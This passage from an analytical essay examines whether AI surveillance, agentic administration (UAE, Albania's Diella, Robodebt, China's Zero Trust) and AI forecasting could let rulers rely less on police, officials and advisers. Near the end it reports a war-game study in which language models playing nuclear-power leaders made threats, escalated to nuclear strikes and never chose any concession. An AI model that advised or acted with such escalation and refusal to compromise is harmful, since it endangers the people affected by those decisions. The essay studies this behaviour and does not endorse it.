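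The results can both be true, because a police force can spend more, arrest more and recruit fewer people at the same time. Xu measured spending, part of which pays for equipment, while Beraja and colleagues measured hiring. The technologies also differ. Golden Shield began by gathering information that nobody had collected before, while facial recognition speeds up work that officers had done with photographs. Neither study covers a period when large numbers of police refused to work, so neither can show how far a government could shrink its force and still survive a walkout or mutiny.

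### Ten threats in a million people

The hardest limit on automated policing may be the number of false alarms. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, gives the example of a hypothetical system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, and gets 99% of cases right. That system would wrongly flag about 10,000 people.

It finds all ten or misses one. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, which is about 10,000. The chance that any one flagged person is a real threat is

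(0.99 × 10) ÷ (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990) ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Raising accuracy helps less than one would hope. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% the system flags 1,000 innocent people, and it needs a rate of 0.001%, one mistake in 100,000, before half of those it flags are real threats.

Whether 10,000 false alarms overwhelm a police force depends on how long each one takes to check and how often the police repeat the scan. Suppose a city has 2,000 officers who each work 1,800 hours a year. The table shows how much of their time one scan would take.

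| Work on each flagged person | Hours per person | Total hours | Full-time officers for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file and close it | 1 | 10,000 | 6 |
| Visit and question | 4 | 40,000 | 22 |
| Full investigation | 40 | 400,000 | 222 |

A city's police could easily handle the workload in the first two rows. Fully investigating everyone flagged would take 11% of the force. But if the system runs every week and flags a different 10,000 innocent people each time, even short visits would occupy about 1,150 officers, more than half the force. Many of the mistakes would recur, because people such as night-shift workers keep the same odd hours, and the police could learn to ignore those people. The actual workload lies somewhere between these cases, but nobody outside the security services has published the numbers needed to calculate it.

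The arithmetic also depends on the regime wanting to avoid punishing innocent people. Regimes usually do, because false arrests create new opponents and waste labour, but Xinjiang's government was willing to accept them. It interned nearly two-thirds of the people the platform listed in that week of June 2017, on grounds so broad that most were presumably no threat to anyone. It could do this because it had recruited a huge force and used it against a minority whose anger was unlikely to spread to the Han majority elsewhere in China. A ruler who treated the whole population this way would need to police everyone as heavily as Xinjiang did.

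Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better models will not remove the problem, and rarity is only one of their reasons. They also argue that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. Chinese internet users use puns to get past censors, and people under police surveillance can leave their phones at home or talk in person. The third reason is that the people who supply the data have incentives to distort it. A local official whose superiors demand stability will suppress alerts, one whose superiors demand vigilance will inflate them, and a vendor has an incentive to overstate how reliable the product is. The computer's score then looks more trustworthy than the reports it is based on.

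They accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect and want to identify or find him. Confirming that a face matches a photograph on file is much easier than predicting which of a million people will become a dissident.

### If investigation became cheap

According to this argument, human verification is the bottleneck. The police can act on the machine's alerts without checking them and punish thousands by mistake, or they can have people check each alert and lose the machine's speed. Language models may let them avoid this choice, because they can do much of the checking.

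The journalist James Ball argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that existing AI models could combine many sources of surveillance data, analyse them in real time, and advise the police on whom to seize and where. A little over a decade ago, when Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data on a huge scale, the agency had more data than it could analyse. The one clear success it could show Congress for the billions it had spent was catching an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Seth Lazar, a philosopher Ball interviewed, says that people still have their liberties only through "the good fortune of incompetence".

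If an AI agent investigated each of the 10,000 flagged people by reading their messages, travel records and purchases, it might clear 99% of the innocent and wrongly clear one in ten of the real threats. The police would then receive nine real threats and about 100 innocent people, instead of nearly 10,000 innocent people. Fully investigating those who remained would take about 4,400 hours, a year's work for two or three officers instead of 222.

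These assumptions are generous, however, because the second check helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If the system flags a man because his cousin is a known activist, and the agent then reads the same family records, it may well repeat the error. An agent that cleared only half of the innocent would leave 5,000 of them flagged. The verdict also cannot be tested against any fact. A detective looking for a thief can find the stolen goods, but a person who might join a protest next year has not done anything yet, so the agent can only judge how much he resembles people who have protested.

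Cheaper investigation does not prevent the evasion Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. If the three factory workers from the earlier example make their plans on a walk, their phones will hold no record of them. An AI agent could try to find out, and Ball imagines hundreds of FBI-run personas that spend months winning the trust of activists' chat groups. His scenario is hypothetical, although he maintains that the technology for it exists. An agent also cannot correct for an official who never entered the complaint that started the trouble. Cheaper investigation therefore weakens the argument from rarity considerably but leaves the other two mostly intact. It makes a quiet year easier to police, and it probably makes rulers more confident than the evidence justifies.

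In an uprising, by contrast, most flags are correct. If 100,000 of the million take to the streets, the same 99% system correctly flags 99,000 of them and wrongly flags 9,000 others, so more than nine flags in ten are right. The police then know whom to arrest, but the arrests take a lot of officer time. If arresting and processing a person takes ten officer-hours, the 99,000 arrests need 990,000 hours, or about six weeks for all 2,000 officers working twelve-hour days and doing nothing else.

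### Iran's cameras and the uprising of January 2026

Iran tested AI surveillance on a national scale. In September 2022, a young woman named Mahsa Amini died in custody after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and protests under the slogan "Women, Life, Freedom" spread across the country. The government later installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. Police texted warnings and impounded the cars of repeat offenders.

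This use of the technology made sense for the government. Patrols that dragged women into vans had set off the protests, and a text message causes no struggle for bystanders to film. Yet women kept appearing in public without the headscarf, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say the cameras were failing to stop the disobedience even before 2026. The cameras could identify a woman well enough. But when very many women ignore the warnings, a government has to decide whether to seize that many cars, and people see that it can't punish everyone.

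In January 2026 millions of Iranians joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. The cameras did not prevent them. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the government's survival to live ammunition and to foreign Shia militias, who perhaps found it easier than Iranians would to fire on Iranian crowds. The government acknowledged a little over 3,100 deaths. HRANA, a US-based human rights group that documents individual cases, had confirmed about 7,000 by February. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000.

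Even by the lowest figure, men with guns carried out a massacre. If enough of them had refused, as the forces in Leipzig did, the government would have fallen despite its surveillance. Too few refused, perhaps more because of pay, belief and fear of what a new government would do to them than because of any technology.

A ruler who survives because of armed men may find that they expect to rule. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that protects Iran's clerical system, was once the regime's chief instrument of coercion and has since become the regime itself, according to an article in the Journal of Democracy (2026). The article attributes the change to the American and Israeli war against Iran, so the uprising is at most part of the cause.

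### From detection to arrest

Lian calls this gap the last-mile problem, a term from logistics, where the final stretch to the customer's door costs the most. Lian predicts that AI will raise autocrats' costs in unexpected ways, and Xu's findings suggest one possibility. Easier detection produces more names, and someone must be ordered to act on each one, which creates more chances to shirk.

Gunitsky's partial answer is to watch the police as well. Patrols will soon shirk less if their commander can see from location data when they never went to an address. But watching adds little once most of the patrols in a city refuse orders together, as with a ministry whose staff have walked out.

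Rulers can impose some punishments without sending anyone to confront the person. Officials can use a database to fine a driver or freeze an account, and China's Health Code could keep a person off a train during the pandemic. Such measures work on anyone who relies on systems the state controls, and a clerk can apply them to thousands of people without meeting any of them. But they can't physically remove someone from a square.

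Police also benefit from being able to make arrests later. In February 2026 a 15-year-old girl in Russia wrote the name of the dead opposition leader Navalny on a bus stop, in a district that anti-extremism officers were monitoring, and in June a court sentenced her to 70 hours of compulsory labour. Police used surveillance footage to identify a pensioner who wrote "No to War" on buildings, and he received three years of restricted freedom. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026), which reports both cases, argues that a state has less need for displays of force if citizens know that it can identify them afterwards. The six weeks of arrests in the example above needn't take place during the uprising. If the government survives, a few loyal officers can work through the list over several years. China's authorities did this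 on a smaller scale when they detained some of the White Paper protesters after the crowds had gone home.

Fear of later arrest based on recorded faces should keep some people at home. This fear has less effect once protesters believe the government will fall, since a fallen government could not arrest them. Recording faces therefore helps a ruler most against small protests, when everyone expects him to be in power next year.

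Robots might one day close the gap. In Chinese cities, robots patrol public places, scan faces for people the police want, and follow a person they recognise. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, they operate without human input most of the time. Drones also watch from above. Elsewhere, police drones can search for a hidden person with thermal cameras, and some forces have used them to drop tear gas. Remote-controlled robots enter buildings ahead of officers. Together, these machines can find and follow people and do some of the searching.

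No police force is publicly known to let a machine complete an arrest. Officers have to restrain a struggling person without killing him, search him, get him downstairs and put him in a vehicle, perhaps while his neighbours block the door. A robot that pinned someone down for a few minutes until officers arrived could reduce the number needed on patrol, but officers would still have to come. Detention can be more automated because prisons are designed to make prisoners' behaviour predictable. Cameras and remote locks already let fewer guards watch more prisoners. Guards still handle fights, illness and transfers, and a few of them are enough to open the doors.

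Killing is much easier to automate than arrest. In 2016 police in Dallas used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman, and armed drones kill far more people in war. A government in Iran's position in January 2026 might therefore be able to replace some of the men who did the shooting before it could replace the men who make arrests. But shootings are the kind of repression that does a ruler the most harm. Xu, summarising earlier research, lists international sanctions, lower economic output, further mobilisation and splits within the elite as consequences of large-scale, indiscriminate violence. Rulers prefer to arrest the right few hundred people early, and they still need willing police to do that.

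## Civil servants: the Emirates' plan for AI agents and China's monitoring of officials

Most government employees do civilian work such as issuing permits, paying pensions, assessing taxes and keeping the records that the police search. They can disobey an order without appearing to, because much of their work depends on judgement that nobody else checks.

In 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, wrote a sabotage manual for civilians in enemy territory. It advised people in offices to refer matters to committees, demand written orders and apply all regulations to the last letter. An official who does this looks conscientious, so his superiors find it hard to punish him. Wang Yongzhi, who ran a county in southern Xinjiang, took a greater risk. He quietly released more than 7,000 people from the internment camps, and the party dismissed him and announced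 that it would prosecute him. Outsiders know about it because somebody inside the Chinese political establishment leaked more than 400 pages of documents to the *New York Times*, which published them in 2019.

Senior officials can also refuse orders. In 1972 a White House lawyer handed Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax agency, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters put it in a safe and did nothing. Such refusals stop one order. In rare cases a civil service can stop a government, if enough of its members refuse together, as they did in Germany during an attempted coup in 1920.

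### The Emirates' plan

The most ambitious plan to hand administration to AI comes from the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies where most residents are foreigners. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that within two years half of the government's sectors and services would move to "Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making". Agentic AI carries out a series of steps with software tools instead of only answering questions. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he also said the government would assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopted it.

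The wording later became weaker. When the cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, its target was a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM. The government could meet that target without taking any decisions away from officials, for example by having them ask agents to find files. Translation may explain some of the change, since The National's report on the same meeting, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026), calls the technology "assistive AI".

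The agents the government has delivered so far look more like assistance. In May it launched four, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes the procurement agent as support for procurement teams and the customer-service agent as a way for staff to find information faster. The tax agent helps to verify data and review returns, but the description doesn't specify who makes the final assessment. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* reports that in June the government announced 90-day sprints in which 50 federal entities would develop their own agents, and that the project's strategy team works on the principle "human leads, AI enables".

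The public will notice the change most through Mira, an assistant that lets people ask for government services in their own words. It is due in March 2027 and will focus first on work permits, passports, health care and education. The announcements up to late November 2026 contain many targets but no count of the services that agents already complete by themselves.

### What people still approve

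In August the government published a design guide for these services. It requires an agent to explain the steps to the customer and get the customer's approval before acting, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026). Unusual cases go to a specialised employee, and customers can object to the result. The approval requirement protects customers but doesn't give officials a chance to refuse.

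In October, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said officials had mapped every federal service and judged that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. In the other 30%, they judged the risk of a mistake too high. The target of half of all services is therefore about 71% of those the government thinks suitable. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that he drew a "red line" at decisions affecting a person's livelihood and said that the institution deploying an agent, not the agent, is responsible for harm. He gave passport renewal as an example of a suitable task, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026).

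Mira's first services include work permits, which don't fit easily with the red line because a foreign worker who loses a permit loses the right to earn a living in the country. The government could address this by letting agents approve applications and sending every proposed refusal to an official. Officials would then handle only those cases, and one who wanted to protect an applicant could still grant the permit.

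Every federal AI agent must also connect to what Al Olama calls a control tower, which logs its actions and reasoning for people and other agents to audit. No government has comparable records of why its human officials acted as they did. An agent that departed from its instructions would leave a trace, whereas Walters left only a sealed list in a safe. The people who audit the logs would have a good deal of power, and they would be far fewer than the officials.

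The number of services moved to AI agents doesn't show how much work has moved, because half of a government's services might account for nearly all of its transactions or hardly any. Ministers judged on speed also have a reason to count generously, for instance by including a service in which an agent fills in the form and an official still decides. That official could follow the prime minister's instruction to the letter, meet the target and keep his job as it was.

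It is unclear whether the Emirates' rulers want fewer officials. The cabinet approved training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, as part of the programme described in Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Gulf monarchies have long used government jobs to share oil income with their citizens. A ruler who replaced those employees would depend less on their work but would have to find another way of keeping their support.

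### Russia's estimate and Albania's minister

Maksut Shadaev, Russia's digital development minister, told a Moscow forum in April 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". This is not comparable to the Emirati target of half, which concerns services rather than people. A digital minister also has an interest in large estimates, so his remark is much more useful as evidence of what a senior Russian official was willing to say in public than as a forecast.

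In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he promised that it would manage and award all public tenders, and that this would make them free of corruption. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online platform, helping people and businesses obtain official documents.

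The promise soon narrowed. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* noted that Diella would not run procurement alone. Rama said he was delegating only the fast processing of data to it, not final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Spanish newspaper *El País*. In October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, was still giving dates for when AI would enter procurement. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported a start that autumn, but the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives autumn 2027.

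Rama defended Diella by arguing that Albania is a "nation of cousins", where everyone knows somebody, and that technology has no friends. But anti-corruption prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the state agency behind Diella under house arrest, in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. Whatever the courts decide, automating the award of contracts would move the opportunity for corruption to whoever sets the criteria and maintains the software.

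### How much office work agents can finish

AI agents' test scores vary widely depending on how much of a job the test includes. In January 2026 Mercor, an American company that recruits professionals to help train AI models, published a benchmark called APEX-Agents. Investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, in which an agent has to find what it needs among the files and software of a simulated project and then deliver finished work. The best model completed 24% of the tasks. A month later Google reported a score of 33.5% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro.

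OpenAI's GDPval test is easier in one important way, because each task is self-contained and comes with the material the model needs. The tasks come from 44 occupations, some of them in government, and experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had matched or beaten the professional in 83% of comparisons. The two tests' results are compatible, since writing a good memo from a folder of documents is easier than working out which documents matter. Models have improved a good deal since then, so current agents probably fail less often.

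Neither benchmark resembles the work of a passport office, where cases are far more uniform than a banker's projects and the difficulty is volume. Suppose that a renewal takes ten steps and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. It would complete about 90% of renewals without a mistake, leaving about 96,000 faulty ones a year in an office that handles a million. If the agent always notices its mistakes, it can pass these cases to an official. At half an hour per case, 27 full-time officials could clear them, compared with 278 to process the whole million by hand.

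The saving is real, but the ruler would still depend on the 27, who would get the cases that need experience. They are enough only if the agent detects its own failures. When it misses one, nobody in the office learns of it until the applicant complains.

### Robodebt

Australia removed officials' checks on a large scale using simple arithmetic rather than AI. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, had long compared the earnings that benefit recipients reported with their tax records, and staff investigated any difference. From 2015 to 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt automated most of this work. Staff had handled about 20,000 cases a year, but by late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

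The tax office knew what a person had earned in a year, but the benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight. The program divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight unless they proved otherwise. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The program would spread her A$13,000 over the whole year and count A$500 a fortnight as undeclared income while she was on benefits. Under a simplified rule that reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, it would bill her A$200 for each of those 13 fortnights, a total of A$2,600 that she did not owe.

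According to the figures before the Federal Court in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it from about 381,000. It had to repay that money and cancel the remaining debts, and it paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Centrelink, later warned her superiors that the agency was claiming money that people did not owe. A royal commission that reported in 2023 examined both warnings. The warnings failed to stop the scheme, partly because it no longer needed somebody like Taylor to approve each debt. Officers had previously been able to look into a debt they thought was false and decline to raise it, but now Taylor could only write to her managers,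 who could ignore her.

So a government can automate an unlawful policy long before AI agents become reliable, if it accepts the mistakes. Robodebt ended when the Australian government conceded in court, in November 2019, that debts based only on averaging were unlawful. A dictator with obedient courts would not have to concede. But he would have sent false bills to hundreds of thousands of people who had no particular grievance against him before, and he would have fewer officials to tell him about the problem.

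### Permits, taxes, courts and inspections

Administrative work can require discretion, a person's physical presence, or someone who can be held accountable for the decision. The table shows how much the main kinds of work require each of these.

| Work | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and licences | Check eligibility, approve clear cases, make payments | Decide refusals and unusual cases, investigate suspected fraud |
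| Tax collection | Match returns with records from employers and banks, choose whom to audit | Settle disputed valuations, negotiate, seize property |
| Courts | Search past cases, draft judgments, flag unusual sentences | Hear witnesses, take responsibility for the verdict |
| Inspection | Analyse sensor readings and satellite images, choose which sites to visit | Enter buildings, take samples, question staff |

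Decisions on benefits and licences are the easiest to automate, because a correct answer usually depends on records the state already holds. Tax on salaries is almost as easy. Employers withhold and report it, so the government already depends more on payroll departments than on assessors. Small traders and the very rich need more human attention, because their income is harder to see and they dispute the results. If software had done Walters's job, someone would still have had to enter the names on Nixon's list, but no official in Walters's position would have had to agree.

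Courts are different because people expect a judge to have heard them. China has equipped its courts with AI that drafts documents and monitors judges by flagging judgments that depart from similar cases. Yet in December 2022 its Supreme People's Court said that AI could not decide cases in place of judges and that its output could serve only as a reference. A party that controls the courts could abolish this rule whenever it liked, but it has reasons to keep it, because a judge's signature gives a verdict some authority and leaves an individual to blame if the verdict proves embarrassing. Albania's opposition raised the question of blame when it asked whether the police would arrest the programmer if Diella made a mistake.

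A legal requirement for a human decision is therefore easier for a ruler to overcome than the need for physical inspection. A ruler can remove the requirement by decree, but someone still has to go into the restaurant kitchen or the mine. Inspectors also supply many of the facts that automated offices rely on. If a building inspector takes a bribe to record a fire escape that doesn't exist, the AI licensing agent will approve the building.

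If an entire civil service stopped work after its government had automated routine services, pensions and renewals would probably continue for weeks, so the public would feel the strike much less. Unusual cases would pile up. New births, deaths and businesses would go unrecorded wherever registration needed a person, and nobody could safely change the rules when a benefit rose or a tax was cut. Automation would take away most of the strikers' immediate leverage, leaving them with pressure that builds slowly. That delay could be enough to get a ruler through a three-week crisis, if the people who run the systems keep working. In the Emirates, these would include employees of outside companies. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud are among the 17 partners in FedAI, the government's platform for building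 agents.

### China's Zero Trust system

Monitoring officials requires much less of AI than replacing them, and China tried it early. The *South China Morning Post* reported in February 2019 that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the party's discipline bodies had developed a system called Zero Trust to find corrupt officials. It drew on more than 150 central and local government databases and looked for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings or a government contract going to a relative. Since 2012, it had flagged 8,721 officials for offences including embezzlement and nepotism, in trials in 30 counties and cities. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

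Local governments began to switch off the monitoring system in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored. According to the newspaper, the system also gave poor explanations of how it reached its conclusions. A discipline official in Hunan, one of the places where the system remained in use, said that staff still had to verify each result and that people made the final decision.

Local officials could defeat Zero Trust because their departments kept many of the records it searched, and their superiors, who might appear in its results, decided whether to keep using it. The logs in the Emirates' control tower will meet less resistance of this kind because they record AI agents, which have no patrons in local government. China's national leadership also had other ways of frightening officials. Ordinary party inspectors punished about 1.5 million people in Xi Jinping's first five years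 in power, so he could let an unpopular trial lapse. A leader who cared more about the system could have put it under central control, making it much harder for local officials to stop.

Corruption is easier to find in records than disloyalty. An official may spend a bribe on a flat or a car, whereas a file he delays on purpose looks like any other late file. But a ruler can use evidence of corruption selectively, against disloyal officials. If he has a list of thousands of compromised officials and leaves them in their jobs, they have a strong reason to obey.

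### Nagawa's argument about bureaucratic autonomy

Maria Nagawa, a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford, believes such monitoring threatens democracies as well. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* she argues that officials can resist abuses of power only because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do. States now collect far more data on their own staff, and AI can merge records that used to sit in separate systems. An illiberal leader can therefore identify officials he considers disloyal and punish them in large numbers. Many of the laws that protect officials' independence date from before anyone could assemble such data, and she wants them updated.

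Zero Trust supports the first half of her argument, since it merged the records and found people. But powerful officials stopped it to protect themselves, with no help from any law, so its end is less encouraging for her remedy than it may seem. In a democracy, a law barring the government from combining personnel files with, say, tax records or private messages could work while courts still enforced it. It would have to be in force before a leader wanted the data, because afterwards he would have a motive to block it and perhaps the votes.

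Monitoring is also likely to work better on officials than on the general public, because quiet obstruction in a ministry may be common while dissidents are rare. If 100 of a ministry's 1,000 employees are obstructing a policy and a system judges 90% of employees correctly, it flags 90 of the obstructers and 90 of the 900 others. Half of the accusations are right, compared with one in a thousand in the earlier example of ten dissidents among a million people. A real system would probably be less accurate, because obstruction can look like overwork, but even a much less accurate system could give a leader a useful list.

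If the law requires him to prove misconduct, he can act against only a few of the 180. If it lets him dismiss officials at will, he can remove them all, losing 90 who were doing their jobs. The 820 who remain will know how he chose, and they may stop obstructing him. They may also stop telling him that a policy is failing, since a warning can look like disloyalty too.

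## Advisers and the inner circle: what a ruler learns from people and from machines

Frightened officials tell a ruler less, so he relies more on the ministers, security chiefs and friends he sees every week. Vladimir Putin's circle faced a hard test on 23 June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin turned on Russia's defence ministry. Prigozhin owned the Wagner Group, a private army that had fought for Russia in Ukraine. His men took over the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove towards Moscow. According to Russia Matters, some of them reached Kolomna, about 120 km from the capital. Prigozhin then accepted a deal to call off the march and move to Belarus.

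*Putin Appeared Paralyzed in First Hours of Wagner Mutiny* (The Moscow Times, 2023), which summarises a *Washington Post* report, says the security services warned Putin at least two or three days before the mutiny, yet he issued no orders for most of 24 June. The *Post*'s sources were Ukrainian and European security officials, who had reason to make Putin look weak. He did denounce the mutiny as treason on television that morning, and he may have held back to avoid a battle on the motorway. But if the officials are right, he was warned in good time and didn't know how to respond.

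Meanwhile the rest of the elite had to show whose side they were on. Many regional governors declared for Putin, but some of their statements were vague and late, and *Prigozhin's mutiny as a stress test for the Putin system* (2023), from the Polish research centre OSW, suggests these governors may have been playing for time. The defence intelligence company Janes (2023) thought a senior Kremlin official had probably coordinated the governors' messages, and attached most importance to the apparent support of the intelligence services. Even some pro-war Telegram channels wavered, according to DFRLab's *How Russian pro-war Telegram channels addressed the Wagner mutiny* (2023).

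An AI system might have given Putin the warning and perhaps good advice about it. But it could not have replaced the support of the intelligence services, which mattered because they command armed men.

### The winning coalition

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors call everyone with some say in choosing the leader the "selectorate". The "winning coalition" is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. Where voters elect a president directly, the winning coalition is about half of them. In a dictatorship, it may be a few hundred officers, ministers and businessmen, few enough for the leader to reward personally.

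Suppose a dictator needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000 and has $1 billion a year to share among them, or $1 million each. A rival can promise the same, but once in power could choose any 1,000 of the 100,000. A supporter who defects therefore has about a 1% chance of a place in the new coalition, worth $10,000 a year on average. Ignoring anything the rival pays in advance, the dictator can keep all 1,000 loyal for a little over $10 million a year and spend the rest as he likes, so the theory predicts that leaders with a small coalition and a large selectorate will last longest.

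Automation makes a ruler's supporters cheaper to keep loyal only while they remain easy to replace. Suppose machines do the work of 900 of the supporters. If the dictator can still pick the other 100 from anybody, their loyalty costs him only about $1 million. If he has to pick them from the 500 people who command troops or have rare skills, a defector has a one-in-five chance of sharing the billion with 99 others. That chance is worth $2 million a year, so keeping all 100 loyal costs about $200 million.

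Ministers and magnates are hard to replace when they bring something of their own. A defence minister has a chain of command, and a magnate may have payrolls, factories and television stations. Prigozhin had brought Putin soldiers, money and a following, and could turn all three against him. Russia's economic officials command no troops, and a ruler values such people mostly for their expertise. *Fighting spirit*, a study of these officials that the European think tank ECFR made after the mutiny, quotes a senior central banker who says "We did not betray the president" and argues that nobody in the government's economic bloc had sympathised with Prigozhin. Of the people in an inner circle, an AI adviser would compete most directly with officials like these.

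### The "virtual Bismarck"

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names strategic advice as one of four ways AI could strengthen autocracy, alongside autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda. He imagines AI systems forming a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could serve a government or an individual as a "virtual Bismarck", after Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister who outmanoeuvred Austria and France and united Germany in 1871. This adviser would improve a ruler's diplomacy, military planning and economic policy, and work out how best to use the weapons, surveillance and propaganda.

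He regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as plainly illegitimate, but finds it harder to draw a line around strategic advice, because democracies need good strategy to defend themselves. He mainly fears that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so that a handful could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Advice by itself would not bring that about. The real Bismarck's plans depended on the Prussian army, and Kaiser Wilhelm II was able to force him out in 1890.

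### Forecasting

Today's systems are far from Amodei's country of geniuses, but they have improved very quickly at one part of an adviser's job, forecasting. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in predicting public events, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Contestants estimated, for example, the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Those who stayed closest to the truth for longest scored best. The winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

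The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover events only about four months ahead. In February Metaculus, the platform that runs the cup, still ranked its professional forecasters ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. But in July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate benchmark, found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, reports that result and compares the tournament wins to exhibition matches.

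Any government can already afford AI forecasting systems. Human superforecasters, the small group with the best forecasting records, can charge more than $10,000 and take a week to answer a question that an AI company answers in ten minutes for a few dollars. Mantic, a British AI forecasting start-up, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

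A ruler, though, mostly needs to know what will happen if he does something. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence, and he refused. If a forecaster had told Putin that the chance of a mutiny was 10%, Putin still would not have known whether to enforce the order. He would have needed one estimate of the chance if he enforced it and another if he did not. Estimates of 20% and 2% would have given him good reason to wait, whereas 11% and 9% would have meant that enforcing the order would hardly change the risk.

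AI has been weaker at these conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on them about a year ago, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts consulted for that article thought AI systems were still behind the best humans and expected gradual improvement. Plotters also hide their plans, so the news and published data that forecasting systems largely work from may not reveal them. A ruler could add secret intelligence, but no public contest shows how much that would help.

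### War games

Strategy is harder to score than forecasting, so researchers study it by having models play games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis, over 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the choice knew this was an accident.

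Deadlines changed how the models behaved. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a time limit but won six of the eight that had one. Claude won all six of its games without a limit but only two of six with one. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the second-last turn and mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then won by threatening a strategic nuclear strike.

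All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule escalated moves by GPT-5.2 that were already extreme. After a nuclear move, from posturing upwards, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model ever used any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, even when it was losing.

Putin ended the Wagner mutiny with a concession. Within hours of calling Prigozhin a traitor, the Kremlin agreed to drop the charges and let him leave for Belarus. The concession was temporary, and FIIA's *Russia after the Wagner mutiny* recounts that Prigozhin died two months later when an explosion brought down his jet. But the deal stopped the column, and a strategist that never considers giving way might have advised Putin to fight.

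The experiment is limited as evidence about advisers because the models played leaders with assigned personalities rather than advising a human leader. Payne had no human players to compare them with, and he notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the scenarios could explain part of the change. Companies have also released stronger models since.

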